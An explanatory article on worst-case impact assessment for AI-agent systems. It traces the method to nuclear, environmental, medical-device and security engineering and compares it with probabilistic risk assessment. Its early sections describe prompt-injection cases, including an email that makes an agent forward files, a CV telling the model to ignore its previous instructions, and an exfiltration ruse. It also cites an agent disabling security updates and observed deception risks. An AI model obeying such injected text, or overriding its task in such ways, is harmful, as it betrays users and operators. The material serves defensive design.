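# Worst-case impact assessment for software systems with AI components

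## What is a worst-case impact assessment?

Worst-case impact assessment is a way of designing systems. The designer assumes that a component has failed, or that an attacker controls it, works out the worst that could follow, and changes the design until that outcome is tolerable. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they postulate accidents, called design-basis events, that a plant must withstand however unlikely they are. Software designers have a new reason to use this method because many programs now contain an AI component, a part whose output comes from a trained model, and nobody can guarantee what such a part will output.

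*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a scenario that illustrates the kind of problem a worst-case impact assessment can catch in advance. A company uses an agent, a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out, to install software patches, and gives it write access to the whole file system so that it can do this. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply the security patch on every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The deletion succeeds because the agent's own permissions cover it, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group.

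A worst-case assessment starts from what the agent is able to do, whether or not the company trains the model to refuse such requests. This agent can write to any file, so the designer assumes that it will write to the files where it would do the most harm, and finds that it could wipe the logs, and much else, on every machine the company owns. If the company cannot accept that outcome, it has to narrow the agent's access, perhaps to the folders where patches go. The designer then repeats the assessment on the new design. Whatever harm remains possible is the residual worst case.

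The example contains both a likelihood and an impact, which are easy to confuse. Likelihood is the chance that someone sends such a request and that the model goes along with it. Impact is what the company loses if that happens. Probabilistic risk assessment, the main alternative method, estimates both and combines them. A worst-case assessment assumes the failure happens and looks only at the impact, so narrowing the model's permissions improves the result, but making the model less likely to fail does not. An organisation can still consider likelihood when deciding how to act on the findings. The Australian Signals Directorate, for example, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility together.

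Components also fail for different reasons. Some failures are accidents. In another of the directorate's examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they force reboots. Other failures happen under adversarial control, where an attacker decides what the component outputs. The component can do the same things in either case, but an accident produces one of them more or less by chance, while an attacker looks for the most damaging one and can try repeatedly. A design that keeps the harm tolerable when an attacker chooses the output therefore covers accidents as well.

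In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to consider both accidents and attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, they were to consider what would happen if an AI agent got its task wrong, exceeded its remit or was manipulated. Problems do occur without an attacker. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a cyber security test in which risks of autonomy and deception appeared in the real world without specific prompting. AISI then notified the code-hosting platform GitHub.

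### Language models, agents and permissions

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a given text, adds that token to the text, and repeats this until it has produced an answer. On its own, the model only outputs text. An agent wraps the model in ordinary software so that its output can lead to actions. Besides the model, an agent usually has external tools, external data sources, a memory, and a workflow for planning.

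A model's text becomes an action through a tool call. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works under the Model Context Protocol, an interface for connecting models to tools. A server lists its tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model outputs a tool's name and values for its arguments. Ordinary software then runs the operation, such as sending an email or querying a database, and adds the result to the model's context window, the text the model uses to make its next predictions. The argument values matter most for security because the user has not chosen them and, unless a developer adds a check, no ordinary code has vetted them. They depend on everything in the context window, including any document the agent has fetched.

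A permission is an operation the system lets a component perform, or data it lets the component read. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent's permissions directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. Its examples of excessive permissions are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. According to *LLM agents security duality (2026)*, a survey of the field, manipulating a model that has tools produces incorrect actions, whereas the same manipulation would otherwise produce incorrect text.

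### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

Prompt injection is text, placed in content that a language model reads, that makes the model act against the instructions of its operator or user. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise an email that contains a line telling it to forward all files to an outside address, and the agent forwards them. The attacker only had to send an email and didn't need a password.

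The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post the NCSC published in December 2025, David C warns security professionals against taking the comparison seriously. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting whatever a visitor types between the quotation marks of `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ''`. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the first character closes the quotation early, and the rest, which should have been treated as data, becomes part of the command. It adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer.

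The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder, `WHERE name = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats the text only as a value, so nothing the visitor types can alter the command. If the text contains a command, the database searches for a customer with that text as a name and finds none.

A language model has no such blank. It receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted content as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. David C gives the example of a recruitment system in which the developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the CV follows. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A human reader would see at once which sentence came from the employer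 and which from the candidate, but nothing enforces a difference in how the model handles them.

Developers try to supply the boundary by running detectors over incoming text, training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, or marking untrusted passages as data. David C accepts that some of these techniques make an attack harder, but all of them impose a distinction on a technology that does not have it. He is most wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording. He concludes that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries provided for SQL injection. Martin R had written in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, published by the NCSC in August 2023, that no failsafe measure would remove the risk, and more than two years of research had not changed the centre's view.

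Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop every attack. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* points out that an agent has to read data to judge it. That data can skew the judgement without containing any command. For example, a shopping agent may buy a poor product because somebody planted flattering reviews. The boundary would not prevent this, because the agent is already treating the reviews as data.

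### An "inherently confusable deputy"

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than treating prompt injection as a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a component that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *LLM agents security duality* traces the problem to a 1988 paper by Hardy. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a modern version, in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

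Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose authority it is using. David C thinks the problem can't be fixed in a language model. According to Baig and colleagues, this is because the usual fixes assume the deputy can reliably tell instructions from data.

The post comes closest to defining the whole method when it explains what this means for a designer. When a system calls tools based on a model's output, the impact of an injection is the worst that could come of "giving an attacker direct access to those tools/APIs" (an API is an interface through which one program operates another). The designer leaves the model out of the assessment. To assess an assistant that can read a mailbox and send messages from it, the designer imagines an attacker logged in to that mailbox, reading the password-reset emails and writing to the owner's bank.

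Baig and colleagues put the same thought into a formula, for a service that keeps the data of many customers, or tenants, in one database. Let $E(p)$ be the set of tenants whose data a user $p$ may see. A program acting for the user names one tenant, $t$, and the service checks that $t$ belongs to $E(p)$. If a model supplies $t$, an attacker who controls the model can name each permitted tenant in turn, and every request passes the check. One injection can then reach

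$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in E(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

which is every row belonging to every tenant the user may see, however little of it the task required. In the property-management system that they studied, most users had a small $E(p)$. Operators of whole portfolios had a much larger one, and an agent working for such an operator exposes every property in the portfolio.

Baig and colleagues assume that the attacker has complete control of the agent, and deliberately give the model no credit for the injections it resists. One of their reasons is that passing any number of tests puts a bound on the failure rate but does not rule failure out. Even a low failure rate can let many attacks through. If a filter misses one malicious message in a thousand, and 50,000 malicious messages arrive in a year, about fifty get past it. A design that holds when the attacker fully controls the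 agent also does not need proof that such control is hard to gain. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) likewise places the model outside the application's trust boundary, treats successful injection as feasible, and studies whether the surrounding software executes the model's output.

The NCSC's formulation understates the worst case by counting only tools. An assessment also has to count the people who act on the system's output. *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) describes an attack that works through the user. The injected text has the model find private data, such as sales projections, and encode it so that it looks like gibberish. The model then displays an error message asking the user to paste the code into a certain website to recover lost data. A user who does so leaks the private data. The recruitment system has the same weakness if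 a recruiter simply follows its scores, even if it has no tools.

Since injection remains possible, David C recommends deterministic safeguards, which are limits that ordinary code enforces and that no text given to the model can change. He cites a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that reads email from strangers could then do only what its owner would let a stranger do.

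That rule removes the reason for building some products. The post acknowledges this, and says that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Australian Signals Directorate is stricter and tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice seems inconsistent with the opening of the same document, which says that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

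### Related names

Engineers know much of this under other names. One is "assume breach", a principle of zero trust, the network security approach that gives no user or machine standing trust. In announcing its zero trust guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2021) described the approach as assuming that a breach is inevitable or has already occurred, and its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) still lists the principle. Microsoft explains "assume breach" as minimising the "blast radius" and segmenting access.

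Blast radius means how much damage one compromised or faulty part can do. Willison used the phrase for language models in 2023, and DIGIT reports that the NCSC applied it in August 2026 to agents that interact with many systems. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on trust and authorisation in agents, cites a more exact definition, in which a graph shows which subjects may access which resources, and a subject's blast radius is the set of all resources it can access.

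These expressions all assume that the component will fail, but they do not form a single standard with agreed steps and an agreed test for what is acceptable. The NCSC's August 2026 advice is interim, and formal guidance is still in preparation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

A worst-case impact assessment examines what the system around a model would let the model do. It differs from a legal impact assessment of an algorithm, which starts from the system's intended use and examines how that use affects people and their rights. It also differs from tests that measure a model's maximum capability, such as those AISI runs with internet access and without the provider's safety classifiers.

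## Where did the practice of assuming failure come from?

Engineers and regulators were assuming failure long before anyone built an agent on a language model. They adopted the practice separately in nuclear safety, environmental law, safety-critical software and computer security, often because nobody could confidently estimate how likely failure was.

### Nuclear reactors

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to license power reactors of several designs, with very little operating experience of any of them. The agency judged each application on its own because it knew too little to write general standards (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). Engineers were unsure how radiation would affect reactor materials, or how water would react with the metals in a reactor. In 1956 the chairman of the AEC's safety advisory committee told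 Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

A reliable estimate of the probability of a reactor disaster would have helped. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), an earlier committee was worried in 1950 about explosions at the Hanford production reactors, and said its concerns would go away if someone could show that a disaster was a one-in-a-million event. General Electric, which ran the reactors, tried to produce such estimates but had too little operating data and computing power.

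Regulators therefore started from a postulated accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, has defined the "maximum credible accident" as one whose consequences no other credible accident would exceed. According to the NRC, analysts generally took this to be a substantial core meltdown that released radioactive material into the containment building. They then calculated the dose people nearby would receive. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history of the industry, describes the siting rules of 1962, which set limits of 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. These limits determined the size of the empty area needed around the plant and of the thinly populated zone beyond it.

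The maximum credible accident was a worst case limited in two ways. Experts could leave out anything they thought too unlikely to be "credible", which reintroduced an unquantified judgement of probability. The calculation also assumed that the containment building would stay intact and leak only at its design rate.

Design-basis events extend the same idea from choosing a site to designing the whole plant. The designer works through a list of postulated events, such as a broken coolant pipe, an earthquake or a flood of a stated size, and shows that the safety systems can handle each one. The single-failure criterion adds the assumption that a component of the safety system also fails while the system is responding. For instance, if a plant needs one diesel generator to run its emergency cooling, the designer has to provide at least two, since one may not start. The NRC's design criteria still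 require a plant's own power supplies to work "assuming a single failure".

According to Wellock, a 1965 draft of the design criteria applied this criterion to the systems that shut the reactor down, and a 1967 draft extended it to electric power, the removal of leftover heat, and the cooling of the core and the containment building. Between the two drafts, experts reviewing two large new reactors had realised that a melting core might burn through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment building, a possibility they nicknamed "the China syndrome". Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that engineers had previously been able to claim that no radioactivity would escape even in the worst accident, and that afterwards they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely.

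The 1967 draft was weaker than the 1965 version in one respect. The 1965 version required the containment building to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". Regulators had stopped assuming that a whole safety system would fail and were relying more on the assumption that one part of it would.

Redundant generators don't help if the same fault stops all of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisory committee, warned in 1969 that this could happen to scram systems, which shut a reactor down in an emergency. A defect had already disabled the scram relays at a West German reactor despite their redundancy. Epler estimated that a scram failed about once in a thousand demands. A typical plant had events that called for a scram every year, so a country with a thousand reactors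 could expect about one such failure annually.

General Electric put the odds below one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the figure between one in 100 and one in 10,000, so informed people disagreed by a factor of more than ten billion. The AEC's staff set an informal target of one in ten million for any single accident scenario, but finding out whether a reactor met it would have taken generations of operation.

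### WASH-1400 and the return of probability

Other critics thought postulated accidents were arbitrary. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed looking at a range of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences. General Electric complained that the AEC's list overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones.

The AEC also had a political reason to want probabilities. In 1957, its study WASH-740 had estimated that if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, the accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The study had only a poll of experts on how likely this was, not a calculated probability, and opponents of nuclear power quoted it for years. An update in the mid-1960s estimated perhaps 45,000 deaths in the worst case because reactors had grown, and the AEC did not publish it. According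 to Wellock, one commissioner clearly hoped a new study would bring good publicity, saying, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

The new study, WASH-1400 (the *Reactor Safety Study*), was published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led nearly 60 experts who traced chains of component failures and combined their probabilities, a method now called probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. The draft put the chance of a serious core accident at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, far above the one in a million that the AEC had expected. Most of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures, and much less came from the large accidents that designers had prepared for. This is still among the best evidence that designing against a short list of dramatic failures can leave a system exposed to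 ordinary ones.

Critics nonetheless attacked the study for incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little outside review. They objected especially to the executive summary, which compared well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with Rasmussen's very uncertain estimates of reactor risk. A review group appointed by the NRC concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a small loss of coolant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania turned into a partial meltdown after the operators responded wrongly. WASH-1400 had identified this kind of accident, though its overall risk estimate was unreliable.

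NUREG-1150, which the NRC published in December 1990, repeated the exercise for each of five plants and gave uncertainty ranges as well as single estimates. For a typical pressurised water reactor, it put the average chance that a given person nearby would die soon after an accident at about two in 100 million per year, against an NRC safety goal of 50 in 100 million. Since then, PRA has supplemented the postulated accidents without replacing them. A plant must still survive its design-basis events, and PRA helps to identify events that the list omits.

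The list of events a plant is designed to withstand can also include the right kind of event but underestimate its size. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami was higher than the plant's designers had allowed for, and the water knocked out most of the backup generators at once. The NRC's regulations now include a section on events beyond the design basis.

### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in January 1970, requires US federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The Atomic Energy Commission left the most severe category of reactor accident, "Class 9", out of its statements because it judged the probability to be about one in 100 million. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted stronger support for that estimate than judgement.

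In November 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees the act, issued a general rule for harms that an agency did not know enough to predict. Most agencies had to follow it from July 1979. Council on Environmental Quality (1986) reprints the text. The agency first had to disclose that information was missing. If the information was essential to the choice and the cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it. If the cost was exorbitant, or if nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it still wanted to go ahead, it had to analyse the worst case and say how likely it was.

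Ignorance was therefore no longer a reason to leave out a harm. Yost (1983), who had led the drafting of the rule as the council's general counsel, explains the reasoning in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*. He wrote that nobody in their right mind would go forward with a reactor that had a 60 percent chance of melting down within ten years, so that case needs no special analysis. The analysis matters when the catastrophe is improbable, which is why governments do not put reactors in the middle of Washington despite the industry's good safety record.

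The leading case, *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), concerned a port for oil supertankers in Galveston Bay, Texas. The Army Corps of Engineers argued that it did not have to consider a tanker losing its entire cargo there, because this was a remote possibility. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the rule already dealt with remoteness by making the agency state the probability alongside the worst case. The court also said that the agency could still approve the port after publishing the analysis. In this respect the rule was weaker than worst-case assessment in engineering, since an agency only had to describe a bad outcome and could leave the project as it was.

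In 1983 the council proposed requiring the analysis only for harms above some threshold of probability. Yost said this would defeat the purpose, and the council dropped the idea the following year. By then it feared that the worst-case requirement was leading courts to demand more than the "rule of reason", the doctrine that an impact statement need not cover remote and highly speculative consequences (Council on Environmental Quality, 1985). In 1986 it withdrew the requirement, calling it an unproductive method that could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

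The replacement kept more of the old rule than this language suggests. Agencies still had to disclose what they did not know and evaluate low-probability catastrophes, but the evaluation now had to rest on credible scientific evidence rather than "pure conjecture". The council declined to prescribe PRA or any other technique in place of worst-case analysis. It also stopped requiring agencies to state a probability, although it encouraged them to give one where the data were reliable.

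A 1989 law review note, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, disputes the council's explanation. It argues that the council dropped the rule because it worked too well, giving opponents of dams and ski resorts an effective way to challenge them in court. This is an inference from who complained. Businesses did send 81 of the 184 comments on the proposed change, more than any other group, and environmental organisations defended the old rule. However, an agency trying to hide bad news would have had little reason to keep the duty to examine improbable catastrophes. Yost had also counted fewer than five published decisions on worst-case analysis in the rule's first four years, so the burden on agencies was probably smaller than they claimed.

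The appeals court for the western states kept requiring worst-case analyses anyway, reasoning that the rule had only written down what judges already demanded under the act. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about how a proposed ski resort in Washington State would affect a herd of some 30,000 mule deer. The Forest Service estimated that the herd might shrink by 15 percent, while the state's wildlife agency thought the loss could exceed half. The appeals court had told the Forest Service to obtain better information or analyse the worst case. The Supreme Court held that NEPA had never required a worst-case analysis, though the old rule may well have been a permissible reading of it. It also held that the council had given good reasons for the change, including that dwelling on highly speculative harms distorts decisions.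 The justices added that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost.

Five weeks before the ruling, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. Exxon said it was the first such spill in nine thousand passages. The rule has not come back, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the repeal of the rule's replacement, along with all the other regulations the council had issued to implement the act.

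The complaint about endless speculation is serious for any worst-case method, because someone can always imagine a worse case. Worst cases are somewhat easier to bound for software than for a bay or a deer herd, because a designer can list the tool calls an AI component can make and check that list against a record. The effects of a tool call, or of a person believing a false answer, can still be hard to bound.

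### Medical devices and aircraft

Software engineers had a more technical reason to distrust failure probabilities. Suppose a factory runs a thousand pumps of the same type for a year and ten of them fail. The pumps wear out roughly independently, and next year's conditions will resemble this year's, so one percent a year is a reasonable forecast. A second pump is also a good backup because it is unlikely to wear out on the same day.

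Code does not wear out, but a design error is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. A record of past failures shows how often such inputs arrived. It is a poor guide to future failures if the program moves to a new setting or someone deliberately searches for those inputs. Correcting an error also changes the program, so the old record describes a slightly different one.

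The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket failed in June 1996 because of a fault in guidance software reused from the slower Ariane 4. The software tried to store a speed-related value in a space too small to hold it, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The board of inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, noted that the designers had provided for random hardware faults but had treated software as correct until shown to be at fault. It recommended that designers instead assume software was faulty until shown to be correct.

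Testing cannot easily show that a system is as reliable as aviation requires. Regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single computer would have to run for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

IEC 62304, the 2006 international standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to assume that their software will fail, with a probability of 1, when they classify it by the harm it could contribute to. Class C covers death or serious injury, Class B covers lesser injury, and Class A covers software that poses no danger of injury. The standard requires this assumption because, according to its explanatory notes, experts have not agreed on a way to estimate how often software fails.

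The program that sets an infusion pump's flow rate belongs in Class C because its failure could cause the pump to deliver a fatal dose. The manufacturer therefore has to follow the most demanding development process. A lower class is possible if something outside the software, such as a mechanical flow limiter, would keep the dose safe. Under the version amended in 2015, a check inside the same software does not justify a lower class. The manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, but may still consider how likely that failure is to lead to an injury.

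Aviation uses severity in a similar way. Under DO-178C, the guidance that regulators accept for airborne software, a safety assessment assigns software a level based on what would happen to the aircraft if the software malfunctioned: A if the result could be catastrophic, B for hazardous effects, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives for planning, testing and review, while Level D software must meet only 26. Meeting these objectives does not yield a failure rate, and the guidance warns against inferring one from the level.

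Both standards mainly use the worst case to decide how much work to put into making the software correct. That helps less with an AI component, because nobody knows how to make a language model verifiably correct, as a developer can with a flow-rate calculation. The flow limiter is the closer precedent, since it keeps the patient safe whatever the software does.

### Computer security

Security researchers reached similar conclusions by thinking about what programs are allowed to do. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One was least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. They argued mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and added that it leaves fewer programs to investigate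 if someone misuses a privilege. Neither benefit depends on knowing how likely the error is. The patching agent's write access to every file, including the firewall logs, violated this principle.

Norm Hardy's paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988) showed that a program can do harm with privileges it was given for a good reason. Hardy described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the records.

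The user could not overwrite the billing records directly, but the compiler could, and when it opened the file, nothing recorded whether it was using its own authority or the user's. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Under this scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the user had no capability for the billing records.

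The last of these ideas concerns whole networks. Companies used to defend the boundary between their network and the internet and largely trusted whatever was inside, so an attacker who stole one employee's password could often move from machine to machine with little resistance. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularised the name "zero trust" for the alternative in 2010. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a general design in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), which applies "assume breach" by having organisations treat their own network as no more trustworthy than anyone else's. A separate component checks each access request against a policy, wherever the request comes from.

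"Assume breach" goes further than least privilege did in 1975, when the main argument was about accidents and errors, because it assumes an intruder is actively looking for the next thing to reach. It still does not assume that everything has failed. The component that checks requests has to work, much as reactor analysts in the 1960s needed the containment building to hold. NIST lists subversion of that component first among the threats to a zero trust network.

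## How does it differ from probabilistic risk assessment?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and worst-case assessment both start from a list of things that could go wrong. In PRA, the analyst weights the harm from each item by its likelihood and adds up the results, while in a worst-case assessment the designer looks only for the most harmful item.

### How PRA works

An engineer using PRA describes each risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) credits this three-part description to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick.

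An event tree is one way to work out the likelihood. It starts from a single event and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Imagine an assistant that reads a company's incoming email and can send replies. Suppose that 100 emails containing injected instructions arrive in a year. A filter misses 10 percent of them, the model obeys 20 percent of those that get through, and the employee who approves outgoing messages lets 25 percent of the resulting bad ones go. The company can then expect

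$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$$

leaks a year, or one every two years. The employee stops another 1.5 a year.

A fault tree works backwards from an outcome to avoid. The analyst asks which failures could produce that outcome and joins them with AND and OR gates (Jackson, Raman et al., *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Here a leak requires the filter to miss the email AND the model to obey it AND the approval step to fail. The approval step fails if the employee clicks without reading OR if someone has switched it off. The smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the leak are called minimal cut sets. This tree has two, one for each way the approval step can fail.

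The analyst then multiplies the frequency of each outcome, $p_i$, by its cost, $c_i$, and adds the results:

$$R = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

If a leak costs 200,000 euros on average and a blocked one costs 1,000 euros to investigate, the total is $0.5 \times 200{,}000 + 1.5 \times 1{,}000 = 101{,}500$ euros a year.

A single total does not distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. An accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years both average one death a year. Analysts therefore often draw a curve showing the probability that the loss will exceed each possible size.

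Touzet and colleagues reproduce a ladder of six levels of analysis from a 1996 paper by Paté-Cornell. At level 0 the analyst has only identified the hazard. Level 1 is the worst case, level 2 a plausible upper bound, level 3 a single best estimate, and level 4 a single risk curve. At level 5 the analyst draws several curves to show how much the experts disagree. Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the higher levels when the stakes are high. On this view, a worst-case assessment is a starting point until the analyst learns more. That advice is reasonable if the data exist, but an analyst without them can still draw a curve, and it will look as precise as one based on data.

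### The worst-case rule

Let $F$ be the set of failures that the designer has decided to assume, and let $C(d, f)$ be the harm that follows if failure $f$ happens in design $d$. The worst-case impact of the design is

$$W(d) = \max_{f \in F} C(d, f)$$

The formula contains no probabilities, so in the email example, attacks that the filter and the model usually stop still count in full. The formula also leaves out the average cost of a leak. If the mailbox contains merger plans whose leak would cost five million euros, the worst case is at least five million, because an attacker who controls the assistant will look for the most valuable thing in the mailbox.

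Whether the employee's approval counts as a safeguard depends on $F$. If the designer assumes only that the AI component fails, the approval step still works and may prevent the leak, but it doesn't work if the designer also assumes that the employee can be fooled. Two competent people can therefore get very different worst cases for the same system, so the result means little unless they state their assumptions.

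Both methods can leave out failures. Jackson and colleagues report a concern from their workshop that many current AI risk models give only lower bounds because they cover only some of the scenarios. A worst case is also only a lower bound if $F$ leaves out the most harmful failure. Leaving out less harmful failures doesn't change the maximum, whereas in PRA each one would have added to the total.

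The designer turns the formula into a decision rule by picking the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin.

### Two designs

Suppose a company is choosing between two designs for an agent. If an attack succeeds, Design A loses 1,000,000 euros. Design B has narrower permissions and loses only 10,000 euros, but the agent is less useful, which costs the company 20,000 euros a year whether or not anyone attacks. Let $p$ be the probability that an attack succeeds in a given year, and assume for simplicity that this happens at most once a year. The two designs have the same expected cost when

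$$1{,}000{,}000\,p = 20{,}000 + 10{,}000\,p$$

which gives $p = 20{,}000 / 990{,}000$, or about 2 percent. Above that, B is cheaper on average.

Now suppose the lost function costs 400,000 euros a year. B then pays for itself only if $p$ is above $400{,}000 / 990{,}000$, or about 40 percent.

| Cost in one year (euros) | Design A | Design B, 20,000 version | Design B, 400,000 version |
|---|---|---|---|
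| No attack succeeds | 0 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| An attack succeeds | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 410,000 |
| Expected, if $p$ is 1% | 10,000 | 20,100 | 400,100 |
| Expected, if $p$ is 10% | 100,000 | 21,000 | 401,000 |
| Expected, if $p$ is 50% | 500,000 | 25,000 | 405,000 |

Maximin uses only the row in which an attack succeeds, so it favours B at either price. It would favour B until the lost function cost 990,000 euros a year, even if the chance of an attack were one in a million. A designer who counted only the damage from attacks would favour B however much the lost function cost.

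The 400,000 version shows the problem with this. Suppose the company's security team can say only that $p$ is between 0.5 and 20 percent. The whole range is below 40 percent, so A is cheaper on average, by at least 200,000 euros a year, even at 20 percent. The team can therefore choose A without a more precise estimate of $p$.

The same range does not show which option costs less in the 20,000-euro version, because the break-even point of 2 percent falls inside it. But if the company chooses B and $p$ turns out to be 0.5 percent, it overspends by about 15,000 euros a year, whereas if it chooses A and $p$ turns out to be 20 percent, it overspends by 178,000. Worst-case reasoning gives a sensible answer here because protection is cheap and the estimate of $p$ is poor.

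Expected cost can also mislead when the estimate is good. Suppose everyone knows that $p$ is 1 percent. A then costs 10,000 euros a year on average and B costs 20,100, so A looks better. But if the company has only 500,000 euros in reserve, one successful attack bankrupts it, and the chance of at least one in ten years is roughly 10 percent. An average is a good guide for an insurer that can spread losses over thousands of clients, but less so for someone who has to stop after the first loss. The analyst can correct for this by assigning a cost to bankruptcy, but somebody has to decide what that cost is.

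### Why probabilities are hard to obtain for AI components

Everything above assumed that $p$, or at least a range for it, was known. For a power grid, engineers can get such numbers by dividing the grid into generators, transformers and breakers, and combining the failure rates of the parts according to how they are connected. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) contrasts this with AI, where nobody knows how to divide a neural network into parts with their own failure rates.

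An analyst can instead measure how often the whole model fails, but as with other software, the measured rate may not hold after an update. Most deployed models stay the same until someone updates them, so Wisakanto and colleagues overstate the problem when they compare it to modelling a "control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". But the company using a model often does not control when its supplier updates it, and the documents the model reads change every day.

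Failures can also share a cause. Suppose a company has one model write messages and a second model check them, and each misses a malicious instruction one time in a hundred. If the misses were independent, both models would miss the same instruction one time in ten thousand. If the two models learned from similar text and the same trick fools both, the figure could be close to one in a hundred. The analyst can't calculate it without knowing how the failures are related. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has forty-five. They say that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified.

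An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1 percent and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{500} \approx 0.993$$

or 99.3 percent. A component that resists 99 percent of attacks sounds safe, and against a single accident it might be. To keep the chance of any success in 500 attempts below 1 percent, the company would need a success rate of about one in 50,000 per attempt. Demonstrating a rate that low with the usual 95 percent confidence would take about 150,000 test attacks without one success, and the test attacks would have to resemble the ones that real attackers will use.

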